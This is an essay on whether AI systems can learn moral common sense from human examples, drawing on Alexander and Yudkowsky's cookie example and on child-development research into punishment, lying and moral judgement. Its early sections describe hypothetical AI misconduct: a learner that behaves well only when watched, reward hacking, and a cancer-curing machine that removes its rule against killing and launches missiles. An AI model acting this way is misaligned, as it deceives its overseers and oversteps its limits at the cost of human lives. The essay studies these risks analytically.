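# Whether AI systems can learn moral common sense from human examples

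## The cookie example and the argument drawn from it

Moral common sense is the everyday ability to tell which acts are wrong, why, and how seriously, in unfamiliar cases. Most adults have it, though few could write down the rules they follow. Whether an AI system can learn it from human examples is an open question in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. The question matters in practice because developers cannot foresee every situation in which a system will act and depend on it to apply what it learned from some cases to others. Children do this fairly well, but people disagree about how they do it and whether a machine could do it the same way.

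*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI Goals* (2023) is the transcript of a chat between Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher. Alexander gives the example of parents who punish a five-year-old for trying to steal a cookie. The punishment fits "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught" equally well. In Alexander's account, the child's brain tries both rules. But five-year-olds are bad at judging when they can get away with something, so the parents catch the child even when the child expects not to be caught. Because the second rule keeps failing, the brain settles on "never steal", and most people keep that rule for life.

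Alexander had put the general question to Yudkowsky a few minutes earlier. He said that punished children learn some mixture of the two rules. A few people, such as sociopaths, learn only to avoid getting caught, while most acquire a real aversion to stealing that grows into a sense of ethics. Most people, in other words, internalise the norm, which means they hold it as their own and keep it when nobody is watching. Alexander took Yudkowsky to be predicting that an AI would learn only not to get caught by anyone able to punish it, and would steal at will once nobody could. He asked why an AI would not internalise prohibitions when most children do. If the answer lay in some feature of the human mind or its training, he said, finding that feature might help people build safer machines. Yudkowsky replied that children have inborn parts from which human morality is built, and that training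 an AI will not supply them.

Alexander offered the cookie case in response to that reply, to show how a child might come to reject stealing without any moral instinct. In the example, the child does so only because of clumsiness and repeated failure. The case is therefore little reassurance about capable machines. A learner that could reliably tell when its teachers were watching would find that "don't steal if you'll get caught" worked very well, and would have no reason to give it up.

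### The argument in six steps

Cases like this can form the basis of a wider argument about what a machine could know about right and wrong, as well as how it would behave.

1. People get most of their moral understanding through socialisation, the process by which a child takes over the norms of the people who raise it and live around it.
2. Examples and punishments alone do not fix what a learner takes from them, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule.
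3. A child has a background that settles which rule it learns. A machine lacks that background.
4. A machine that learned from examples would therefore not know why an act is wrong.
5. Nor would it know how wrong the act is.
6. It would accept trade-offs, including monstrous ones for the sake of some distant good, that a person brought up among people rejects.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several writers have published parts of it, and they do not all hold the same parts. *The challenges of bringing up AIs*, a short essay against raising an AI as one raises a child, closely matches the second and third steps. The essay points out that a machine that behaves like a well-brought-up child may have learned to be friendly, but it may also have learned to lie and conceal, or it may behave quite differently once it leaves the training environment. It may also have the wrong idea of what counts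 as "human" or as "suffering", because it lacks knowledge that people share and find too obvious to teach. This last possibility is an instance of the third step, and it involves no deceit, only wrongly drawn categories that nobody thought to check.

Some people who like the conclusion are less sure of the first step. In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that a machine lacks the relevant background, but they think most of it comes from the structure of the human brain and much less from upbringing. If the background came from upbringing, a machine might get it from a suitable upbringing of its own or from a good enough record of other people's, but no amount of teaching in the ordinary sense will be enough if people are born with it.

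The closest text to the last three steps is Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction to the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Alexander imagines giving such a machine the goal of curing cancer. To choose between research strategies, it must weigh how much cancer each would remove, how fast, and with what probability. A human researcher would also weigh thousands of other considerations, by instinct and mostly without noticing. The machine considers only those three, and by those criteria the best plan is to break into a nuclear base, launch the missiles and kill everyone. This would eliminate all cancer quickly, and it is more certain to work than an untested medicine.

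Alexander thinks that adding a rule against killing does not help much if the goal stays the same. He imagines the machine choosing between obeying the rule, with a 50% chance of a cure within five years, and rewriting itself without the rule, with certain "success" today. If the machine neither understands nor appreciates the rule, the rule is just another obstacle to its goal.

A little arithmetic, which is not in the FAQ, shows why the fifth step matters here. Let the machine score each plan by the probability that it ends cancer, minus some weight *w* for every billion deaths. Medical research scores 0.5. The missiles score 1 − 8*w*, with roughly eight billion people in the world. If *w* is zero the missiles win, as in Alexander's story. But they also win for any *w* below 1/16. A machine could have learned perfectly well that killing is bad, and count every death against its plan, and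 still launch, because it had the size of the wrong badly off. (Most people would not do this sum in the first place, which is a further difference between them and the machine.)

The FAQ does not clearly support the whole argument, however. Alexander considers the objection that so intelligent a machine would realise that people do not want cancer cured in this way. He agrees that it would, but says this would make no difference, because the machine's goal is to cure cancer and includes nothing about what people want. He compares the machine to people who use contraception even though they understand that evolution gave them a sex drive so that they would reproduce. The machine in the FAQ therefore reaches the monstrous trade-off of the sixth step without the ignorance described in the fourth and fifth, and it may know as much as anyone about the wrongness of killing. Elsewhere in the FAQ,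 Alexander attributes the problem to a lack of common sense, which sounds like ignorance again. Ignorance of what people want and a goal that leaves it out call for different remedies, and the six-step argument does not make clear which is the problem.

### Verdict, reason, degree and caring

A phrase like "knowing that stealing is wrong" can cover four things that need to be distinguished. Suppose the cookie belongs to the child's sister.

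A child who says that taking the cookie was wrong has given a verdict, which is a judgement that an act is wrong, permissible or required, without the reason or the degree. This requires very little, since the child may only be remembering which acts led to trouble.

Changing the case shows whether a child understands why it was wrong to take a sister's cookie. Taking the cookie is fine if the sister offers it, but it is still hers if she has left it on the table and gone to bed. Taking her crayons is wrong for the same reason as taking her cookie. A child who has learned only that "taking cookies is wrong" may refuse the offered cookie and see no harm in taking the crayons. A child who understands that these things are the sister's, and that she has a say over them, will judge all three cases correctly without further teaching. Moral understanding means grasping why an act is right or wrong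 well enough to judge changed cases by the same reasons.

The degree of wrongness also matters, meaning how serious a wrong is compared with other wrongs and with any good that might outweigh it. Taking the cookie is a small wrong, much smaller than pushing the sister down the stairs to get it. If a diabetic brother is about to faint from low blood sugar and there is no other sugar in the house, the child should give him the cookie and apologise later. A child who knew exactly why the cookie was off limits could still let him collapse if they didn't know how serious taking it would be.

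Finally, the child may know all of this and still eat the cookie when alone in the kitchen. In that case the child does not care, and nothing anyone could say would change that, because the child has no false belief to correct.

Alexander's two rules differ only in whether the person following them cares about doing right. Someone who lives by "don't steal if you'll get caught" can still give the right verdict on every theft, explain it, and rank thefts sensibly by seriousness, as a competent swindler does. So the cookie case, taken strictly, raises a doubt about whether a machine would care. It gives no direct support to the claims that a machine would not know why an act is wrong or how wrong it is, which need separate evidence. Conversely, a machine might be wholly committed to doing right but have a very poor idea of what that involves.

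Researchers who test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have been making similar distinctions. In *Nature* in 2026, Haas and colleagues proposed separating moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up this distinction and the worry behind it, that a model may copy the appearance of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. According to UAB, the university of one of the team members, the team thinks that existing tests do not establish competence, and that people should want it established before letting a model help decide, for example, who receives an organ transplant.

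Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) make a finer division in *Discerning What Matters*. They had models and people read short scenarios, then name the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why each one matters, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information they would want. This separates the verdict, the reasons and the weights. They defend the separation with a comparison to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their common mistakes, and nobody would call that mathematical competence.

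None of those five tasks measures caring, and it is hard to see how a written answer about a hypothetical case could. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a classification of abilities tested in language models, lists "moral motivation" separately from moral judgement and defines it as consistency between a model's stated principles and its outputs. This consistency is worth measuring, and some models lack it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared 13 models and found that some gave lofty justifications for morally much cruder choices. But passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a system that had learned only to avoid getting caught would also be consistent as long as it treated the situation as a test.

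The vocabulary remains unsettled. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "moral competence" to mean identifying and evaluating the relevant considerations, and "moral agency" to mean acting on moral reasons and bearing responsibility. It concludes that current models lack moral competence if the definition includes motivation and concern for others. Some of the disagreement over whether machines "understand" morality is about which of the four things the word should cover.

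### From Turing's child machine to language models

The comparison between training a machine and raising a child is older than the name "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to program an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program could be short and the rest would come from education. Proudfoot (2017), in *Child machines*, adds that Turing wanted the machine to learn initiative as well as discipline. It would have grown up when it could change its own instructions and make its own choices.

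Turing's account of punishment is close to what engineers now do. He proposed that a punishment signal should make whatever the machine had just done less likely to recur, and a reward should make it more likely. He had tried this on a simple machine, without much success, and he did not think it could be the whole of an education. If the teacher has no other channel, the pupil receives at most one bit of information per signal, so ten signals can distinguish at most 1,024 possible lessons, which is very few. He therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, above all a language in which the teacher could give instructions. He also expected that the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the pupil. Similarly, the parents in the cookie case can see that their child has stopped taking cookies, but not which rule the child has adopted.

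Developers make a language model in stages, and the order of the stages affects how well the cookie case fits. In the first, pretraining, the model begins as a very large set of numbers with random values. A training program feeds it text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. It repeats this over a very large body of mostly human writing. The procedure contains no moral lesson, since the program corrects the prediction of a murderer's speech in the same way as the prediction of a sermon. But the text is full of people accusing, excusing and forgiving one another. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) recalls that until recently it was common to think that moral understanding in a machine would require programming in a moral theory, learning values from people's choices, or some equivalent of human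 moral learning, rather than text prediction.

A pretrained model will continue almost any text in almost any tone. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples of the behaviour they want, such as helpful answers to questions and polite refusals of dangerous requests. In reinforcement learning, which commonly follows, the model produces answers or carries out tasks, a person or another program scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

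Only this last stage closely resembles the cookie example. It involves something like punishment, and the second of Alexander's rules has a known counterpart in reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a route the designers did not intend. If the scorer cannot tell a finished task from one that merely looks finished, training rewards both. But before this stage begins, the model has already been trained on more accounts of theft, guilt and punishment than a child could hear in many lifetimes. The third step of the argument therefore depends on the claim that all this text cannot do what a child's background does, and not only on the observation that a machine has no parents.

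Some critics accept the comparison with children but object to the order in which developers train models. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) criticizes developers for adding values as a corrective after the main training, and proposes including them from the start, with the material in a deliberate order, as in a child's education. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has also recommended that people worried about aligning AI look at parents, grandparents and preschool teachers, who face a version of the problem with every child.

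Alexander himself became more cautious. Late in the first part of the chat, he decided that he had been confusing two kinds of learning. In people, evolution shapes the learner over millions of years, and childhood then teaches it by a different process. In an AI system, he concluded, a single process has to do both jobs. If so, pretraining doesn't exactly match either a child's upbringing or what the child is born with, and the analogy alone doesn't show which of the two a language model is missing.

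## What a child learns when it learns not to steal

Alexander made up the cookie case as an illustration, but psychologists have run similar experiments in which an adult tells a child to leave something attractive alone, leaves the room, and watches through a one-way mirror or hidden camera. The results bear on whether punishment teaches children to leave the thing alone or only to avoid getting caught. Other studies, many of them interviews, suggest how much children of three or four already understand beyond the rule itself.

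### Obedience, fear and internalisation

A boy who leaves his sister's cookie on the table may be doing what his mother told him a minute ago, or he may expect a smack if he takes it. Or he may believe that taking it would be wrong, and would leave it there even if the house were empty. He has internalised the norm only in this last case. His mother cannot tell which reason he has while she is standing in the kitchen, so researchers try to find out what children do when they think nobody can see them.

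Children can behave well when alone for different reasons. Ryan and Connell (1989) place a state called introjection between external control and acting from values that a person has fully taken over. In introjection, a person has taken in a demand that used to come from outside and now enforces it through guilt, anxiety or worries about self-esteem. A boy in this state follows his mother's rule even when she is out of the room, but the rule still feels like pressure, and he may have little idea what it is for. Ryan and Connell compare this with an older scheme by the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who separated compliance (going along to get a reward or escape a punishment), identification (adopting someone's norm in order to resemble them or stay close to them) and internalisation proper.

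Alexander's example allows only two outcomes, "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught". A boy who doesn't steal because he would feel guilty has clearly learned "never steal", since he follows the rule even when no one is watching. He still might not know whether borrowing counts as stealing, or whether it matters that his sister said he could have half.

Toddlers are too young to interview about what they have learned, so researchers have to judge by how they obey. Grazyna Kochanska, a developmental psychologist, distinguishes committed compliance, in which the child willingly does what the parent asks without reminders, from situational compliance, in which the child cooperates but needs the parent to keep prompting. One toddler told to keep away from a plate of cookies may look at it, shake her head and go off to play. Another may edge back towards it whenever the parent stops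 talking. Neither has eaten a cookie, so a parent who checked only for that would think they had learned the same thing. Kochanska regards committed compliance as an early form of internalisation. The evidence is indirect, though, because a child who is placid or very fond of the parent may comply cheerfully without understanding the norm.

### Mild and severe threats

Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, predicted that a harsher threat would produce a weaker aversion to the forbidden behavior. If punishment worked by making children averse to whatever it followed, a harsher threat would produce a stronger one. They tested 22 children at the Harvard Preschool, 11 girls and 11 boys, aged roughly three and a half to four and a half. The experimenter had spent several weeks playing at the school, so the children knew him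 well.

He showed each child five toys, among them a battery-powered tank, a steam shovel and a fire engine. He offered the toys in pairs, asking which one the child would rather play with, and used the answers to rank them from first to fifth. He put the second-ranked toy on a table, told the child not to play with it, and left for ten minutes. In the mild condition he said that he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe condition he said that he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. When he returned, he let the child play briefly with all the toys and then repeated the ranking. Each child went through both conditions, about 45 days apart, and half started with the mild threat.

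No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat, though one or two touched it. However, how much the children liked the toy changed.

| Condition | Children | Liked the toy more | No change | Liked it less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 22 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat | 22 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat, toy taken out of the room | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| About 45 days after a mild threat | 11 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
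| About 45 days after a severe threat | 11 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The immediate difference between mild and severe threats is larger than chance would plausibly produce (p < .003). Aronson and Carlsmith included a no-threat condition because they wondered whether the severe threat had itself made the toy more attractive. It apparently had not, since children also liked a toy more when the experimenter simply took it away. So the mild threat lowered the toy's appeal even though that appeal otherwise tended to rise. Careless answers are also an unlikely explanation. A toy ranked second out of five can rise only one place but can fall three, so random answers should have pushed it down in every condition. But no child ranked it lower in the severe-threat or no-threat condition.

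Aronson and Carlsmith explain the result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when two things they know about themselves conflict. The child likes the tank but is not playing with it. The severe threat gives a child ample reason not to play. A child told only that a friendly adult would be annoyed has less reason, and can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the tank isn't so good after all. Psychologists call this insufficient justification. In an earlier paper on people induced to say something they did not believe, Festinger and Carlsmith put the size of the dissonance at D/(D + C), where D is the sum of everything that conflicts with what the person is doing and C is the sum of everything that supports it.

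With invented numbers, let the appeal of the tank count for 6. If a severe threat counts for 18, dissonance is 6/24, or 0.25. If a mild threat counts for 6, it is 6/12, or 0.5. Dissonance is greatest when the threat is only just strong enough. Below that point the child plays with the tank and has nothing to explain. (The result could also come about without any discomfort. A child might simply notice that she left the tank alone when nothing much was stopping her, and conclude that she can't have wanted it.)

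How long the change lasts is less certain. After 45 days, five of the 11 children who had first heard the mild threat ranked the toy lower than before, compared with two of the 11 who had first heard the severe one. Aronson and Carlsmith call this trend in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and add that one mild threat is a tiny fraction of a child's life.

The ranking also measures liking, which has little to do with right and wrong. A child who no longer likes the tank has not learned that playing with it would be wrong, just as a child who decides that cookies are boring has not learned to respect her sister's property. She may still take her sister's cookies when they are chocolate. A person who has internalised the norm against stealing can want the cookie and still leave it. Aronson and Carlsmith suggest that mildly threatening a child to deter aggressive behaviour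 might lead the child to think less of aggression itself, which would be closer to acquiring a value, but they present this as speculation.

Freedman (1965), in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance*, measured behaviour instead of liking. He forbade children to play with a very desirable toy, under a high or a low threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, he removed the threat and gave those who had resisted another chance to play with it. Those who had resisted under the low threat were more likely to leave it alone again, as dissonance theory predicts. This test is much closer to the question in the cookie case, because children who had learned only to avoid punishment no longer had any reason to hold back. The result needs some care, though, because Freedman gave the second test only to children who had passed the first. If more of the impulsive children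 fail under a low threat, those who remain in that group were more self-controlled to begin with.

Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated a standard test of dissonance, the theory behind these experiments, using an essay-writing task in many laboratories. The replication failed, and Sleegers and colleagues (2024) discuss what can and cannot be concluded from that in *When Replication Fails*. Writing an essay is quite different from a four-year-old's situation with a toy tank, so the failure doesn't refute the forbidden-toy results. It does make the dissonance explanation less secure, and without that explanation there is little reason to generalise from 22 children at one preschool to how children acquire norms.

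The experiment still supports a modest point about obedience. All 22 children obeyed both threats, and an observer behind the mirror could not have told from their behaviour that the two threats had left them feeling differently about the toy. The experiment also gave the children no moral reason to leave the tank alone. Nobody owned it in any sense that mattered to them, and playing with it would have done no harm beyond annoying the experimenter.

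### Harsh punishment and lying

Alexander's story depends on children being bad at concealment, and small children are poor liars. Philip Trum, writing in McGill University's newspaper, gives a typical case from research on children's lying. A child denies having peeked at a hidden toy, guesses that it is a red doggie, and explains that she knows because she saw it. Older children learn to pretend they don't know or to tell a second lie to support the first.

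*Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (University of Toronto, 2011) describes how Victoria Talwar of McGill and Kang Lee of the University of Toronto studied the effect of harsh punishment on this clumsiness. They compared three- and four-year-olds at two private schools in the same West African neighbourhood. At one school, teachers routinely beat children with a stick, slapped their heads and pinched them in public, for offences ranging from forgetting a pencil to disrupting the class. At the other, teachers used time-outs and scolding, and sent children to the principal for serious offences.

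An experimenter who had grown up locally played a guessing game with each child, told the child not to peek at a toy, and left the room. Most children at both schools peeked. When the experimenter asked them about it afterwards, nearly all the peekers from the punitive school lied, compared with just over half of those from the other school. The liars from the punitive school were also better at it. When the experimenter then asked what the toy was, they more often gave a wrong answer on purpose or pretended not to know, matching the six- and seven-year-old liars in earlier studies.

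Talwar and Lee conclude that a punitive environment fosters both dishonesty and skill in lying. To some extent, the children in the punitive school do seem to have learned "don't get caught". But most of them peeked as soon as they were alone, so fear of the stick had not even made them obey. They had also lost most of the clumsiness in lying that Alexander's account relies on. If concealment fails often enough, a child may give it up, but a child who has a great deal to lose may get better at it instead. If so, children are under the least pressure to learn "never steal" where punishment is heaviest.

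The lies are weaker evidence about what the children believed. Even if children at both schools thought equally badly of peeking, those who faced a beating for owning up would have more reason to lie than those who faced a scolding. Talwar and Lee suggest that a learned fear of physical punishment motivated the lying, as Carol Church reports in an article for parents published by the University of Florida. Adults, too, may lie about something because they are sincerely ashamed of it. The comparison therefore shows that harsh punishment discourages honesty, but it leaves open whether the children at the two schools differed in what they thought was wrong.

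Parents, not the researchers, also decided which school each child attended, and parents who choose a school that beats children may run their homes differently. The shared neighbourhood removes some other differences between the groups but not this one. Talwar later led an experiment that avoided this problem because the researchers decided what each child would hear. McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn’t work* reports that the researchers left children alone for one minute with a toy behind them. Of 372 children, 251 peeked, and about two-thirds of those lied about it. Pacific Standard's *Yes, Mom and Dad, I Lied Sometimes—But That’s All Your Fault* adds that the children were between four and eight, and that some had heard they would be in trouble for peeking, while others had heard that telling the truth was important because it was the right thing to do. Most of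 the children who lied had been expecting punishment. This agrees with the school comparison, but it again concerns owning up, and two-thirds of the children had peeked anyway.

A returning adult who asks a direct question can often find out the truth, so none of this shows what children do when they cannot be caught. Economists have a way to test that. In *On the developmental origin of intrinsic honesty*, children as young as three draw balls and report the colour, with a reward at stake. The experimenter cannot check any one report, but can compare all the reports with what fair draws would produce. Suppose, for illustration, that half the balls are red, reporting red earns the reward, and 70 children in 100 report red. About 50 will have drawn red, so some 20 of the other 50 lied, and 30 gave up a reward that they could have had at no risk. Earlier experiments of this kind found that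 older children and adolescents, like adults, behave as if they were averse to lying even when nobody could catch them. A person who had learned only "don't lie if you'll get caught" would have no reason to tell the truth in such a game.

Children also pick up norms from conduct that nobody punishes or rewards. UC San Diego's *Lied to children more likely to cheat and lie* reports that Chelsea Hays and Leslie Carver tested 186 children aged three to seven. An experimenter lied to about half of them, then left each child alone with a toy after asking them not to look at it. According to the British Psychological Society, about 88% of the five- to seven-year-olds she had lied to later lied about peeking, compared with 65% of the others that age. Among younger children, the rate was around 50% whether or not she had lied to them. The older children may have concluded that lying is acceptable,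 or only that this woman could not fairly object to it. Either way, they had learned something about honesty from one example of an adult's behaviour. Alexander's picture of rules that succeed or fail under punishment leaves out this kind of learning.

### Discipline that explains the harm

Besides punishing, parents say things like "look, she's crying, that was hers and she was saving it". The psychologist Martin Hoffman calls this induction, meaning discipline that draws the child's attention to how the act affects someone else. He contrasts it with power assertion, which covers smacking, shouting, threats and taking away privileges.

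Hoffman's explanation starts from children's response to other people's distress, which appears very early. In *Moral Development*, an encyclopedia article, Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) write that newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry, and that by their second birthday most children try at least occasionally to comfort someone in distress. Induction connects that response with something the child has just done. The boy already minds that his sister is crying, and his mother points out that he caused it, which he might have missed. His mother's shouting would instead turn his attention to her and to what will happen to him next. Hoffman thinks parents need some pressure to make a child stop and listen, but too much leaves the child too frightened or angry to take in the explanation.

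If this is right, a child learns different things from the two kinds of discipline, even when the theft is the same. As Alexander says, "You'll go to your room" fits both of his rules. "She was saving it" fits "don't get caught" rather badly, because the child's sister will miss the cookie even if nobody finds out who took it. An explanation therefore narrows down the possible rules in a way that more punishment of the same kind cannot. The child also learns something from it about other cases, such as his sister's crayons.

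It is hard to establish that induction has this effect in real families. Most of the research compares parents who explain a lot with parents who punish a lot, to see whose children behave better or feel more guilt. But a child's behaviour can also affect how the parent disciplines. It is easy to reason with a mild, attentive four-year-old, and the parent of a child who hits and doesn't listen may end up shouting. Parents also pass on their genes, so a calm parent may have a calm child for reasons that have little to do with discipline. And when the same parent describes both the discipline and the child, a generous or gloomy outlook will affect both answers.

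The same doubts apply to related findings. Aronson and Carlsmith cite studies in which children whose parents punished aggression severely were more aggressive, but the punishment could be either a cause of the aggression or a response to it. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* (2022) links parental rejection with cheating and lying in primary-school children, and claims only that rejection "may" foster dishonesty. Talwar's experiment with 372 children avoids the problem because the researchers chose the warnings, but it tested the effect of a few seconds of warning rather than years of upbringing. Hoffman's mechanism is plausible and fits what children know by the age of four, but these studies give no good basis for saying how much of a child's conscience comes from explanations.

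### What permission changes

A child who had learned only which acts lead to trouble would expect an act to become acceptable once adults stopped objecting. The psychologists Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana have used this prediction in interviews to study how children sort rules. The two psychologists distinguish moral rules, which protect people's welfare and rights, from conventional rules, which keep a group in order, such as a rule about what to wear to nursery school. The interviewer describes someone breaking a rule, then asks the child whether the act would be all right if there were no rule against it or if the teacher allowed it.

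Most later work contradicts the view of Piaget and Kohlberg, the founders of this field, that young children confuse morality with convention. Dahl and Srinivasan report that three- and four-year-olds typically say hitting would be wrong even in a place with no rule against it, and even if adults had allowed it. Asked why, they explain that hitting causes harm. They treat conventional rules as ones the people in charge can change.

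This is the most direct evidence against the idea that punishment teaches children only what their punishers dislike. Few four-year-olds have been to a nursery school where the teacher allows hitting, so the child is judging an unfamiliar case, and by something other than what the adults want. The evidence also complicates the first step of the argument, that people get most of their moral understanding through socialisation, because a child who is prepared to say that a teacher would be mistaken has done more than copy the teacher. Adults do react to what infants do, though. Dahl and Srinivasan describe how babies help and hit more often as they approach their first birthday, and how their families respond with strong encouragement and disapproval.

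Dahl and Srinivasan add that new generations sometimes reject the moral views of older ones, which theories of socialisation have not usually tried to explain. Turiel and others in his tradition, known as constructivists, hold that children work out moral views by making sense of their dealings with other people. Such dealings are still part of growing up among people, so this is a problem for socialisation as the handing down of norms and less of one for the wider idea that children need a social life to learn from. (How much of it they bring with them at birth is another matter.)

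Sceptics reply that a child who says "because it hurts" may be repeating a phrase, since most three-year-olds have often heard it, generally after hitting someone. Researchers of infant and adult morality often go further and treat reasoning as peripheral. In their view, people judge by quick emotional reactions and add the reasons afterwards. The interviews cannot rule this out. Still, a stock phrase would not by itself teach a child that permission matters for clothes but not for hitting.

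In the other reply, the philosophers Daniel Kelly and Stephen Stich and their colleagues argue that the neat division depends largely on the schoolyard examples researchers use, and that it breaks down for other kinds of harm. Judgments about harm certainly do vary. Most children everywhere think that unprovoked violence is wrong, according to Dahl and Srinivasan, but people in different cultures disagree about using force to defend one's honour or on the orders of an authority. Someone who accepts violence on orders seems to think that an authority can permit harm, although moral rules were supposed to hold whatever an authority says. Researchers also disagree about whether concerns with loyalty, authority or purity are moral at all, so part of the division may depend on how they use the word "moral".

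Defenders of the distinction can answer that people often weigh several considerations at once. A soldier who fires on orders may think that killing is bad in itself and that defending his country outweighs it. He may also have been told, falsely, that the people in front of him are armed. His verdict then depends on the order or the false belief, even though he still doesn't regard killing as a mere convention. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a researcher can explain almost any awkward verdict by some further consideration. Young children do seem to separate plain harm from plain convention, though this gives little guidance about cases where harm and authority are mixed.

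### Whose cookie it is

Stealing is more complicated than hitting, because permission from the right person makes taking something acceptable. If the cookie belongs to a child's sister, she can give it away but the teacher can't. The child has to know that a particular person gets to decide what happens to a particular object, and that this person may not be the one holding it or the biggest person in the room. A child with no idea of ownership could understand "don't steal" only as a rule against picking things up when people are cross about it.

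Children have at least the beginnings of this idea by their third birthday. Dahl and Srinivasan report that they often protest when one puppet destroys another puppet's property. The children have no stake in the property and nobody has threatened them, so neither greed nor fear of punishment explains the protest. But destroying a thing differs from taking it, and a child might object because something nice got broken or because the other puppet seemed upset. A further test can distinguish these explanations. If a child protests when a puppet tears up somebody else's drawing but not when it tears up its own, the child is responding to who owns the drawing.

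An ordinary four-year-old who leaves her brother's cookie alone knows more than the rule "never steal." She knows that stealing has a victim, and she can take the victim's side even when the victim is someone else. She has a reason not to steal, even if it is a crude one about people being hurt or sad. She also has some sense that the rule covers crayons as well as cookies, and that it doesn't apply when the owner says yes.

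The child has a much rougher sense of how serious a wrong is. Asking her whether hitting would still be wrong with permission only calls for a yes or no, and she could answer every such question correctly while thinking that stealing a cookie was as bad as breaking someone's arm. The ability to weigh one consideration against another seems to develop more slowly. Dahl and Srinivasan describe how children, from preschool into later childhood, become more willing to make exceptions to general principles, accepting, for example, that it is sometimes all right to share unequally or not to help someone in need. Children also keep learning facts that change what their principles require. A four-year-old may be quite sure that a cookie is her brother's and that taking it would be wrong, but need several more years before she can say when she should take it anyway.

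## What is inborn in moral learning and what is taught

A four-year-old who leaves her brother's cookie alone has heard adults talk a lot about sharing, hurting and taking turns. The first step of the argument is that most of her moral understanding comes from the people around her. But she may have been ready for those lessons in a way that a machine is not. If so, a machine given the same lessons might learn something quite different.

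Some people who think children are born prepared for moral learning hold that moral content is inborn, such as a rule against hurting someone on purpose. Others hold only that children have inborn tendencies, such as being bothered by other people's pain or wanting approval, which make some norms much easier to learn than others. Opponents of both views think a child learns morality using only the general abilities she uses to learn chess or the way to school.

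If general learning is enough for children to learn morality, a capable machine with good examples should be able to learn it too. If much of the content of morality is inborn, the first step is false. If children are instead born with certain tendencies, the first step can still be true, because the norms would come from upbringing. But good examples might then help a machine little, because only a learner with those tendencies would take up the norms as children do.

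### Moral grammar

John Mikhail, a philosopher and legal scholar, argues that some moral knowledge is inborn. He models his theory on Noam Chomsky's account of language, in which children acquire a grammar richer than the speech they hear could have taught them, so part of it must be inborn. Mikhail makes a similar argument about moral judgement, using cases like the runaway trolley. Most people think it permissible to turn a trolley away from five people onto a side track where it will kill one, but wrong to stop it by pushing a man in front of it, although that also kills one and saves five. They see a difference immediately, but many cannot explain it.

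Mikhail proposes that people unconsciously divide an act into its aim, means and side effects, much as they divide a sentence into subject and object without having studied grammar. They then apply rules to these parts. Pushing the man uses him as a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect of diverting the trolley. Few parents explain this distinction to their children, so Mikhail concludes that some of this ability must be inborn.

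But children may learn things that nobody explains to them. They hear many accusations and excuses, and "I didn't mean to" is evidence about how people treat intended harm. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that statistical learning from ordinary examples can produce fine moral distinctions. Peter Railton, another philosopher, regards moral intuitions as products of the general systems that people and other animals use to learn what to expect and what to value. On an account like his, someone with no inborn rule about means may still balk at pushing the man, because she has learned from long experience to be wary of anyone who could do such a thing.

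Railton's learner, though, can already imagine how other people feel, and she cares about it. If these traits are inborn, the learning account relies on inborn tendencies rather than inborn rules.

Comparisons between societies point the same way, though not decisively. *How to become good* describes a study of eight societies that differed widely in size, location and how people got their food. The researchers proposed that children everywhere develop a similar psychology for learning norms, and that prosocial behaviour varies because local norms do. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* also describes a growing case for an evolved capacity dedicated to norms.

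However, something can be universal without being inborn, because some experiences are universal as well. Every child grows up among people who smile at some of the things she does and frown at others. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and that norms spread partly in this way. Children everywhere could become sensitive to norms through this experience alone, provided that they like approval to begin with. (That liking might be inborn, of course.)

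### Helpers and hinderers

Babies can help show what is inborn, since adults have had little time to teach them anything. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a puppet trying and failing to climb a steep hill. A Helper bumped it up the hill, and a Hinderer bumped it down. Both age groups then reached for the Helper more often than the Hinderer (Hamlin, 2015, *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*).

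Other researchers objected that the infants might like any character associated with the Climber's bouncing. Hamlin's later experiments tested the bouncing against a social cue, and she concluded that infants prefer the Helper when the Climber gazes towards its goal. That fits the idea that infants understand what the Climber is trying to do, which they would need to understand to see the Helper as helping.

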